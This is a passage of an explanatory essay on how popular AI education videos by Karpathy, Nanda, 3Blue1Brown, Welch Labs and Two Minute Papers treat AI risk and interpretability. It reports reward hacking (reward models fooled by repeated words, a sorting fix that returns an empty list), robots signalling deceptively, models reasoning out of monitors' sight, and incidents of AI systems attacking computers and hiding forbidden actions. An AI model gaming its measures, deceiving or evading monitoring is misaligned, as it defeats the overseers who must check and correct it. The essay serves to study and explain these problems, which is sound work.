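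Developers can add "the the the" to the reward model's training data with the lowest possible ranking. Its score then drops to zero, and the next round of training finds a different piece of nonsense. Karpathy thinks the supply is practically infinite, so his rule is to stop after a few hundred updates and ship the model. (Developers also commonly penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which he leaves out.)

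He gave Patel another example, in which a language model graded solutions to math problems. The reward suddenly jumped, as though the model in training had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions started out sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the grader gave them full marks. So even in a subject with definite answers, training can reward nonsense if a neural network does the grading.

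This example shows clearly what goes wrong when you optimize an imperfect measure, and it would suit a safety explainer. It may also reassure viewers too much, because anyone can see that "the the the" is not a joke. An answer that flatters its reader or glosses over a mistake also exploits the measure, but it can look like an improvement.

Karpathy blames the reward model for being a "lossy simulation" of people. He says reinforcement learning on jokes would work "just fine" if people had unlimited time to judge them. That may be true of jokes, since they are meant to be funny to people. But people misjudge long programs and technical arguments, and a model trained on their real judgments would learn to exploit those errors, just as it exploits a reward model's errors. Many safety researchers would disagree with him on this point.

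Karpathy is right that nobody can game the rules of Go. He also says that checkable tasks such as math and code are much harder to game than a reward model, and that training on them can therefore run almost indefinitely. This overestimates how hard code is to game, since a program can pass its tests without working correctly.

### What the lectures leave out

None of the 24 chapters of the *Deep Dive* is about deception, misuse or loss of control. At the end, Karpathy tells viewers to use models as tools, check their work and take responsibility for the result. He warns that models will "randomly" hallucinate or make arithmetic mistakes. Checking is a good defense against random errors, but a weaker one against a model that has learned to satisfy whoever does the checking, since its errors would collect where the checks are poor. Karpathy's pelican example shows how training could produce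 such a model, but he doesn't make the connection.

He also sees promise in things that worry other people. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000 and which turned out to be brilliant. Karpathy hopes reinforcement learning will lead language models to equally original ideas. He speculates that they might even reason in a language of their own, because nothing makes them stick to English. That would seriously hinder anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

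Karpathy expects people to supervise several AI agents at once, much as factories have a ratio of humans to robots. He points out that agents make mistakes and will need this supervision, but he doesn't discuss what happens if an agent works against its supervisor.

Karpathy gives misuse more attention in *Intro to Large Language Models*, a one-hour talk from November 2023 that ends with a section on security. He outlines how people can talk a model out of its refusals, plant instructions in material it will read, or tamper with its training data. He compares the contest between attackers and defenders to the one around other software. The threats in that section come from people, who either use the model as a tool or target it.

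There is a good case for Karpathy's focus on everyday failures over loss of control. Someone who watches the *Deep Dive* can immediately use a chatbot more sensibly, and will know to distrust a confidently worded biography or a sum done in one step. A lecture on loss of control would give most viewers nothing comparable to act on. Karpathy also shows the failures as they happen, so viewers don't have to take his word for them.

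### Karpathy on losing control

Karpathy's own opinions are more pessimistic than his lectures. Press coverage of the October 2025 interview focused mostly on his forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that he had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" by putting AGI at least a decade away. He told Patel that he used coding agents daily and found them impressive, but that as substitutes for an employee or an intern "they just don't work". He said, for instance, that they couldn't remember what they were told and were bad at using a computer. He explained his ten-year estimate by saying that he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, that he thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and that "it just feels like a decade to me."

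He also expected AI to leave annual economic growth at its usual two percent or so, as computers and smartphones had. Patel objected that AI able to replace workers would be like adding billions of people to the economy, and that growth had jumped before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced but saw no precedent for a sudden jump.

Although Karpathy expects AI to progress slowly, when Patel asked about superintelligence he said the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding". People would build automated systems into everything, and fewer and fewer people would know how it all worked. Patel pointed out that someone can have control without full understanding, since a president has a great deal of power and limited understanding. Karpathy accepted this but said he expected people to lose both. He imagined many competing systems,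 some of which go rogue while others fight them off. Even if each system were acting for somebody, society as a whole could still fail to get the outcomes it wants.

Karpathy considers a gradual loss the most likely outcome, but he didn't say that it would be permanent. A permanent loss would count as an existential catastrophe.

This fear was also his reason for teaching. He felt the AI companies would do much the same with or without him, and his "personal big fear" was that humanity would end up disempowered, as in the film *WALL-E*. Better education could help people keep up for a while, though he called it "a bit of a losing game" in the long run. The *Zero to Hero* syllabus doesn't mention these worries, so someone could take the whole course without learning about them.

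### The job at Anthropic

Karpathy's low opinion of agents did not last. Axios reports that he said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December 2025, two months after the interview, as he pushed the newest models as hard as he could. In March 2026, according to Roytburg, he let a coding agent work unsupervised for two days on the training code of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. On May 19 he announced his move to Anthropic's pre-training team, to do the same kind of research with Claude.

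Karpathy recorded the *Deep Dive* 15 months before he took the job at Anthropic, so the job can't explain what the lectures leave out. It also doesn't show that he shares the company's stated concern about catastrophic risk. People take jobs at AI companies because they think the danger is small, because they think it is large and want careful people in charge, or because the research is interesting. Karpathy said he took the job because the next few years of work on language models would be "especially formative".

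The move fits poorly with what he had said seven months before, when he doubted that he could add much at an AI company and feared that people would stop understanding their own technology. Using AI to speed up AI research is one of the developments that people worried about loss of control fear most, since progress could become too fast for anyone to check. But taking the job is consistent with what Karpathy had told Patel, that this kind of self-improvement was "business as usual", a continuation of what compilers and search engines had done for programmers. His employer doesn't treat speed as an end in itself, and its pre-training delay in November 2026 conflicted with his team's purpose.

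If Karpathy returns to teaching, viewers will have more reason for caution, because he will know things about Claude that he can't tell them and may have a stake in how Anthropic looks.

### Neel Nanda's walkthroughs

Neel Nanda's transformer walkthroughs teach much of the same material, but as preparation for interpretability research. Nanda says openly that he wants this research to reduce existential risk from AI. He made the walkthroughs after working on interpretability at Anthropic, and later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He explains the transformer in one video, and in the next he has viewers write the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the same one used in Karpathy's ninth lecture, checking each piece against the original. Karpathy's learners then train the model from scratch, while Nanda's load the parameters that OpenAI already trained so that they can go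 on to study what those parameters do.

Nanda's purpose barely affects the code. He spends very little time explaining why he teaches it, and viewers who disagree about the risk can still use the lesson. His videos show that a build-it-yourself lecture can be frank about risk without teaching less. But his audience is much smaller than Karpathy's, and many of his viewers came because they were already considering safety research. His videos are therefore little evidence of how Karpathy's viewers, who mostly came to learn to code a GPT, would respond to the same frankness.

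## How lessons on interpretability show what researchers cannot read in a model

Neel Nanda also influenced the 3Blue1Brown lesson closest to interpretability research. In *How might LLMs store facts*, the August 2024 chapter that completes the GPT-3 parameter count, Grant Sanderson builds by hand a piece of a network that stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In the spoken version of the lesson, which is credited to Sanderson and Sun, Sanderson says a conversation with Nanda inspired the layout. Nanda and other Google DeepMind researchers had been studying how models match athletes to their sports. By December 2023 they had evidence that models store such facts in their multilayer perceptrons, but they could not fully explain how.

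### Storing a fact about Michael Jordan

Sanderson assumes that three directions in the space of the model's vectors represent the first name Michael (*M*), the last name Jordan (*J*), and basketball. Researchers use "feature" to mean a concept that a network represents. A vector's dot product with *M* is 1 if the vector encodes the name Michael and zero or negative if it doesn't, and *J* works the same way for the name Jordan. He also assumes that an earlier attention block has copied the first name into the vector for *Jordan*, so that this vector, *E*, encodes both names.

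The multilayer perceptron starts by multiplying *E* by a large matrix, which amounts to taking the dot product of *E* with every row. Suppose one row happens to equal *M* + *J*:

(*M* + *J*) · *E* = *M* · *E* + *J* · *E*

For Michael Jordan this comes to 2, and for anyone else it is at most 1. People who share one of the names, such as the swimmer Michael Phelps, still produce a partial response. To remove it, Sanderson gives the row a bias of −1 and passes the result through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

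| Name in the text | *M* · *E* | *J* · *E* | Sum | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Researchers use "neuron" in a transformer to mean the number after the ReLU. This neuron fires only for the full name, like an AND gate.

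A second matrix turns the neurons' values back into a vector the same length as *E*. Each neuron has its own column in this matrix, which determines what the neuron adds to *E* when its row makes it fire. The perceptron multiplies each column by its neuron's value and adds the results to *E*. If the Michael Jordan neuron's column is the basketball direction, the neuron adds a basketball component to *E* when the text names him and nothing when it names Michael Phelps. The column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

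In real models, rows and columns do work this way, as a matter of arithmetic, but the neuron that represents only Michael Jordan is an invention for teaching. Sanderson and Sun warn that "individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature", so GPT-3 is unlikely to contain a neuron like that.

### Superposition and a corrected demonstration

Superposition might explain why models are hard to interpret. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers each, so at most 12,288 directions can all be perpendicular. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, the model would soon run out. Features whose directions are only nearly perpendicular interfere a little, but the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Sanderson and Sun suggest that this could partly explain why models improve so much with size.

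Sanderson's on-screen demonstration of this was wrong. He starts with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and has a program nudge them until every angle in the plot is between 89 and 91 degrees. The written lesson now explains that the program barely penalized pairs pointing in almost the same or opposite directions, and that these pairs were out of sight at the edges of the plot. Gathering the vectors into 100 perpendicular bundles of 100 could produce a plot like this, but it is no better than having 100 directions. Sanderson now thinks 100 dimensions are too few for what he showed.

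A viewer, Nick Yoder, worked out better figures, which Sanderson and Sun published with the correction. If the angles between directions must stay between 89 and 91 degrees, a space gains few extra directions until it has more than 250,000 dimensions. But if angles as small as 85 degrees are allowed, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion directions.

A rough calculation makes the second figure plausible. In *n* dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√*n*. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions, or about six degrees from perpendicular, and about 0.009 in 12,288 dimensions, or half a degree. An angle of 85 degrees allows a dot product of 0.087, nearly ten times as large, so you could pick tens of billions of directions at random before expecting two of them to be too close. The video's main point therefore holds despite the error. But this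 shows only that there is room for that many directions, and a model in training might not use it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks do use superposition. They trained networks to compress made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover them. One network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When they were zero most of the time, it stored more than two and accepted some interference between them. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had numbers.

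The features have to be rare because they interfere with each other when they are active together. With five features spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only the first active at a value of 1, reading off all five gives 1 for the first, about 0.31 for each of its neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes everything except the first, just as the bias of −1 removed Michael Phelps. If the first and third are both active, they partly cancel, and the reading for each is 0.19, while the reading for the inactive second is 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the second is left, an error the network can tolerate if it almost never happens.

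If GPT-3 stores features this way, each concept would be a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron would take part in many concepts, so reading neurons one at a time would be nearly useless. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Sanderson also calls superposition a hypothesis in the video.

### Welch Labs and the features nobody has found

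In Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024), Stephen Welch traces the difficulty of reading networks to AlexNet, the image recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. He presents it as the point where researchers gave up understanding for performance.

Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) covers attempts to recover some of that understanding. Welch uses Google's open model Gemma, in which 26 layers of attention and perceptron blocks each add something to a running vector, as the perceptron in Sanderson's example adds basketball. He explains that a single neuron in a language model often responds to unrelated things, and that superposition might be the cause. He also introduces the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to undo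 the superposition.

Sankaran (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, puts the idea in one formula:

*x* ≈ *c* + Σ *z*ₖ *v*ₖ

Here *x* is a vector from inside the model, *c* is a constant vector, and each *v*ₖ is a direction that should stand for one feature. The *z*'s give the strength of each feature, and only a few should be nonzero for any one piece of text. Training penalizes the autoencoder when its reconstruction differs from *x* and, in most versions, when it uses too many features at once. It can have far more features than *x* has numbers, because only a few are in use at a time.

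The features come without names. Researchers usually collect passages on which a feature is active and ask a language model what those passages have in common, as Google PAIR explain in a guide to the method. A feature that is active on passages about kettles, geysers and saucepans boiling over might get the label "liquids boiling". The label is a guess, and it may miss what the feature does on passages nobody examined.

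Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which Welch uses, is a set of more than 400 autoencoders. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained autoencoders with millions of features. Researchers can hold a feature's value high while the model writes, which changes the text. That change is good evidence that the feature has an effect and isn't just a pattern people have read into the data.

Welch takes his title from Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher who did much to popularize this field. Olah compared the features that no one has extracted yet to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. Similarly, when interpretability researchers replace a model's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions get worse, so the reconstructions must be missing something the model uses.

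The video treats safety mainly as a question of control. Welch describes how companies use post-training to turn a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant, and how researchers can change a model's behavior by setting its features. He doesn't seem to argue either way about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Still, the title points to the main limit of this kind of control, which is that researchers can only adjust features they have found.

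### The network that adds on a clock

A year later, Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) covered an interpretability success. The network it explains adds two whole numbers below 113 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine is two o'clock.

OpenAI researchers found the odd behavior of such networks in 2021, reportedly because someone left one training during a vacation. Welch says in his notes that he could not reach the team to confirm this. The network memorized its training examples early and failed on all others until much later, when it began to get them right too. The researchers called this grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein.

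Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It converts each number *x* into an angle, 2π*kx*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. That puts the numbers around a circle, so going past 112 leads back to 0. To add two angles *a* and *b*, the network uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*a*)cos(*b*) − sin(*a*)sin(*b*) = cos(*a* + *b*)

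The network then gives each possible answer a score that is highest when the answer's angle matches *a* + *b*. With one value of *k*, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. The network uses several values, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

Welch Labs also explains how Nanda and colleagues tracked this method as it developed. They took the network's output, removed the waves that the clock method depends on, and measured the loss on the training examples. If the network had only memorized its answers, removing the waves would make little difference. But this loss rose well before the network improved on new examples, so the method was forming while the usual measures of accuracy and loss showed no sign of it. This should concern anyone who relies on test scores to find out what a model can do, although this was a tiny network with a very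 tidy task.

The evidence for the clock explanation is unusually strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) pointed out that the explanation predicts the mathematical form of the neurons. When researchers delete the parts of the network it identifies as important, the network performs far worse, and when they delete everything else, the network performs slightly better. The network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, through gradient descent on the same cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

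Yet researchers don't completely understand even this network. In a review of his own post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the work and that the model "has some details we didn't fully understand". One of these is which part of the network multiplies the cosines. Nanda and colleagues thought it was the perceptron, but Welch experimented with the code and found more evidence for the attention block.

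Near the end, Welch discusses a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers found how it determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and an attention block rotates this curve in a way that shows how much room is left. Welch treats this as a rare success in a full-size model, though it explains only how the model breaks lines.

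None of the video's chapters is about safety. In his closing thoughts, Welch borrows Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that training a language model is more like summoning ghosts than building an animal. The comparison is about how strange the models are, and viewers can find it charming or sinister.

The best argument for Welch's approach is that it shows people how hard the problem is. After half an hour on a network that adds two numbers, a viewer has a good sense of what it would take to explain a chatbot in the same detail, which a lecture about black boxes would hardly convey. Welch also makes his claims easy to check by talking to the researchers, publishing his code, and listing his simplifications, including a term he dropped from one formula to avoid a digression. His titles sound more alarming than the videos, but *The most complex model we actually understand* was a reasonable description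 of the field in December 2025.

### The dispute over neurons in 2026

That description now looks somewhat out of date, as do a few lines in both channels' 2024 videos. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons do as well as a sparse autoencoder at breaking the model's activity into a small number of parts. This weakened the case for training a sparse autoencoder before starting to interpret a model.

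In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire says that he now considers superposition a mistake, though he helped produce some of the original evidence for it. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads this combination. Another famous case, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, came from the same kind of model. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it.

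Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many of the odd responses seem to have grown out of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and then *do it yourself*, which no longer contains *iy*.

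In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but some of the jump to 90 percent probably comes from deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the audits preliminary, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly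 easy. The researchers conclude that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, but they also found some "genuinely polysemantic" neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running vector (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). These correspond to the row and the column in the Michael Jordan example. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but it adds *John* in both cases.

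This puts Sanderson's "very rarely" in doubt. It was a fair account of the research in August 2024, but a lesson written today would have to include the finding that many neurons have a main function people can describe. Welch contrasted vision models, whose neurons cleanly detect faces or cars, with language models, whose neurons don't. That contrast was too simple even in 2024, because the cat-and-car neuron was in a vision model. If neurons are mostly readable, some of the problems described in *The Dark Matter of AI* may come from the autoencoders.

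The Michael Jordan example is still not literally true. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can follow them, but no single neuron holds the fact itself.

The new results also do not remove superposition altogether. GPT-3's perceptrons have about 4.7 million neurons, and each adds its column to vectors of 12,288 numbers, so there are 384 neurons for each dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the columns' distinct directions could all be perpendicular only if most columns repeated others. Sanderson's point about nearly perpendicular directions therefore still applies to these vectors, whether or not his point about neurons holds.

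Goodfire's critics have mostly questioned how widely its results apply. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest only 21.5 percent. But because the largest has far more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many per token. Researchers therefore have more to read in larger models, even if each neuron is as clear as before. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) generally admires the work but notes that no outsider knows whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

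The loss figure is also an average over ordinary text, which is a bigger weakness for safety than for science. Weak activations could matter a great deal in one situation in a million and barely affect that average, and safety researchers usually worry about rare situations.

### Almost understood, or sold unread

Viewers could conclude from these lessons that researchers have nearly worked out how models function. The 2026 results encourage this impression, particularly when reported secondhand. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, covered Cammarata's essay under a headline saying that AI is not a black box and that 99 percent of its neurons are clearly visible. That figure comes from the last layer of a small image model that Cammarata had redesigned and retrained. The language model figure was about 90 percent.

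People have also made this claim when there was much less evidence for it. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Researchers working on the problem at the leading AI companies publicly rejected this.

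Even a complete list of what every neuron does would leave a lot of a model's behavior unexplained, because the behavior also depends on how the model combines thousands of neurons on every token. The clock network is the only example in these videos where researchers can use their understanding of the parts to predict what the whole network will do.

Other viewers will conclude that companies are selling something they can't read, which is closer to the truth. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. The team now spends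 much of its time finding out afterward why a model acted as it did, because Anthropic can't read the answer from the weights before release.

Researchers can still read part of what is inside a model, and this is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to help an auditor find behavior hidden in models that had gone through extra training. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of these appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who only asked the model questions might have believed it was gone. This work would not have been possible if neurons were as unreadable as the 2024 lessons suggest.

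Not understanding how a product works doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. The comparison with AI holds only as long as developers can see what a model is doing, and they have relied heavily on the reasoning models write out before they answer. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called this "so convenient" and "very fragile". Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers have less plain English to read while they are still learning to interpret the neurons.

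## How Two Minute Papers presents progress with enthusiasm

Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, the host of Two Minute Papers, treats what researchers still can't do mostly as a reason to look forward to the next paper, whereas Welch Labs builds videos around such gaps. Zsolnai-Fehér has a background in computer graphics, which he has taught at TU Wien in Vienna. He introduces a new paper and talks over footage of its results, which might show simulated honey, a robot hand or an animated wolf. Before the best footage he tells viewers to hold on to their papers, and after it he exclaims "What a time to be alive!" His university page for Two Minute Papers has the motto "Research papers are for experts, Two Minute Papers are for everyone."

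By June 2026 Zsolnai-Fehér had 1.8 million subscribers, and his episodes often ran about ten minutes. Many are about cloth, fire or fluids, subjects where viewers wouldn't expect a warning about AI.

### Two more papers down the line

Zsolnai-Fehér usually judges a method by its potential as well as by what it can do now. In 2019 he covered HoloGAN, a program that generates pictures of objects and lets the user rotate them, though they flicker as they turn. "And this is how research works," he says in a transcript on Hugging Face. Researchers solve part of a problem, then find the flaws and improve on them, so he expected smooth transitions "two more papers down the line".

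Another 2019 episode is about a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's Cube. Zsolnai-Fehér stresses that the hand doesn't know how to solve the cube. An existing algorithm chooses the rotations, and the new part is moving the fingers to carry them out. He wants viewers to remember this distinction above all else in the video. He reports that the hand succeeds about 60 percent of the time on simpler cases and 20 percent on the hardest. He then predicts that it will be much more reliable in two more papers, which he shortens to one because the work is OpenAI's.

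His prediction has a rough model behind it. If each new paper removes a share *r* of the remaining failures, then

failures after *n* papers = failures now × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each new paper halves the failure rate (*r* = 1/2), two papers cut failures from 40 percent to 10 on the simpler cases and from 80 percent to 20 on the hardest. But one paper isn't enough to determine *r* or whether another paper will follow. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team within two years of the Rubik's Cube paper and never published a sequel.

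Other extrapolations have held up well. In 2018 Zsolnai-Fehér praised a method for animating four-legged characters but noted that the characters didn't interact with the objects around them. He didn't predict when that would change, but a little over a year later the same research group published a method whose two-legged characters could walk up to a chair and sit down. The researchers recorded a person sitting, then used software to change the shape of the chair and adjust the motion to fit, which gave them training data for chairs nobody had sat on. The characters' feet also slid less than before.

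He was also right about SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that researchers made because models had passed the human score on an easier set in under a year. When he covered it in 2019, people still scored higher than models, and he looked forward to the results a couple of papers later. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score in January 2021.

Regular viewers will still tend to overestimate this record, because a method that improves gets a second episode and one that stalls usually disappears from the channel, as the cube-turning hand did. He mentions limitations, often with the words "as always", but tends to treat them as temporary. He says viewers shouldn't expect miracles from a fast physics simulator where it lacks training data, then adds, "Yet."

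Extrapolating from current results can make people more worried about AI as well as more excited. Someone who dismisses existential risk because today's models make silly mistakes is ignoring what Zsolnai-Fehér teaches every week. But he mostly extrapolates speed and quality, and rarely asks what a model's bad behavior will look like two papers later.

### Four experiments that went wrong in funny ways

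His 2018 video on AIs that outsmarted their creators is mainly about bad behavior. Weaving Words' *4 Experiments Where the AI Outsmarted Its Creators!* (2026), a set of notes made from the video's captions, describes each experiment. In the first, a robot had to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, so its feet didn't touch the ground at all.

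In the second, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it couldn't open, and expected the arm to fail to pick up a cube. The arm found an angle at which hitting the cube forced the gripper open. In the third, a colony of robots looked for food and avoided poison. Each robot had a light but no instructions for using it, and they came to signal to one another where the food and poison were. When the researchers rewarded self-preservation instead, robots began flashing the food signal near the poison.

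The last experiment was to repair a faulty sorting program. The repaired version always returned an empty list and got a perfect score. Suppose the score counts neighboring numbers in the wrong order. The list 3, 1, 2 has one such pair and the list 1, 2, 3 has none. An empty list has no pairs, so none can be in the wrong order.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The sorting program is a clear case, because its output is useless. The elbow-walking robot also fits, although someone who needs a robot to move with damaged feet might be pleased with it. The gripper barely fits, since the researchers wanted the arm to pick up the cube and it did. The deceptive robots are different because misleading a competitor had become a good way to earn their reward, which had no loophole.

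Requiring the sorted list to contain the same numbers as the original would close that loophole, but others might remain. This score was a short, exact rule, unlike the reward model in Andrej Karpathy's joke example, and it still had a loophole.

Zsolnai-Fehér says the AI will use loopholes instead of common sense. He jokes that if you ask a car's AI to drop all unnecessary weight during a chase, you should "prepare to be promptly ejected from the car". The joke works because the instruction didn't include keeping the passenger alive. Safety researchers make the same point about much more powerful systems.

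The fun in Zsolnai-Fehér's video was already in the paper behind it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by making many variants, keeping the best-scoring ones and varying those again. Its abstract describes programs that "creatively subverted" researchers' intentions and exposed bugs in their code, and it calls the stories scientifically important and "even entertaining".

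Some readers took the four experiments purely as comedy. In the comments on Boing Boing's *AI finds solutions its creators didn't anticipate* (2018), one reader welcomed "our elbow-walking, claw-smashing, deceptive, algorithm-short-circuiting overlords". Another complained about sloppy thinking and pointed out that the AI doesn't "want" anything. That is true, but a program that deletes the list it should sort does the same damage whether or not it wants to.

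### Hide-and-seek and box surfing

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate experiment, in which OpenAI researchers had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders had to stay out of sight, and *Ready or Not* explains that seekers scored when they saw a hider. The agents received no reward for using tools. They learned by reinforcement, and each team's improvement gave the other a new problem to solve.

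| Phase | What the agents do | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams run around almost at random | Seekers |
| 2 | Hiders block the doors with boxes | Hiders |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp against a wall and climb over | Seekers |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramp before the seekers can move | Hiders |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders | Seekers |
| 6 | Hiders lock down the ramps and boxes, then build a shelter | Hiders |

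Zsolnai-Fehér calls the fifth phase "box surfing." He explains that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't standing on the floor, so an agent on top of a box can push itself along and take the box with it. In a few cases, hiders used the simulated physics to throw a ramp away, and a seeker launched itself onto the hiders from a distance. In the sixth phase, the hiders learned to keep the boxes out of the seekers' reach, without anyone having to fix the simulator.

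Box surfing differs from what the sorting program did. The seekers found hiders, as they were supposed to, so the loophole was in the rules of their world rather than in their score. A robot can't exploit a bug in real physics, but an AI agent on a computer works in a world that people programmed, where permissions, tests and security checks can all contain similar mistakes.

Zsolnai-Fehér is delighted by all of it. The agents are "resourceful little critters" with "happy eyes", and he imagines them taunting the other team. At the end he congratulates OpenAI and tells viewers to expect more of "these fun experiments". He says that the seekers seem to have broken the game and that this surprised the researchers, but he doesn't explain why anyone might find the surprise worrying.

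OpenAI was hardly more worried than Zsolnai-Fehér. In its own account, it acknowledges strategies that "we did not know our environment supported" and suggests that this kind of competition may one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Baker and colleagues emphasize tool use and skills relevant to humans in their abstract. For this paper at least, Zsolnai-Fehér expressed more enthusiasm than the researchers but kept their message.

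### What he has said about risk

Zsolnai-Fehér spoke in public discussions of AI policy at the European Political Strategy Centre in 2018 and at a NATO conference in 2019. In Two Minute Papers' *Impressions from the NATO conference*, he says he was happy to attend "as a service to the public". His panel included the director of a Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics and governance. His posts about these events discuss the honor of taking part and the other speakers rather than his own views.

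Risk often appears in the episodes as a joke or a passing example. After OpenAI released its transcription program Whisper in 2022, Zsolnai-Fehér tested it on his name. It spelled the name perfectly, and he joked that this might be a sign of superintelligence. When it got the name wrong on the next try, he concluded, "So, no super intelligence yet, at least not reliably." In the 2019 episode on the physics simulator, he mentions deepfakes only because they are hard to evaluate. He explains that to measure their quality, researchers have to find out how often people believe forged videos are real. He doesn't mention that this also measures how well a forgery would work as fraud.

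Little of his recent work is directly about risk. Of 17 episodes in a partial list from December 2025 to June 2026, only one has a title that clearly refers to AI behaving badly. That episode, from February 12, 2026, covers Anthropic research on how a chatbot can slip out of its role as a helpful assistant. It had about 248,000 views when Summify's *Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane* (2026) summarized it.

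The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it acts as an assistant with its activity when it plays other characters, such as a pirate. The difference gives a direction in the model's vectors, which Anthropic calls the Assistant Axis. If *a* is a vector of length 1 along this direction and *x* is the model's current activity, then *h* = *a* · *x* measures how much the model resembles the assistant. When *h* falls below a threshold *τ*, the software changes *x*:

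*x* ← *x* + (*τ* − *h*)*a*

With a threshold of 2 and a reading of 0.5, the method adds 1.5 times *a*, which raises the reading to 2 without changing anything perpendicular to *a*. Anthropic calls this activation capping. The video describes it as a "speed limit" on personality changes, though the threshold limits how far the model drifts rather than how fast.

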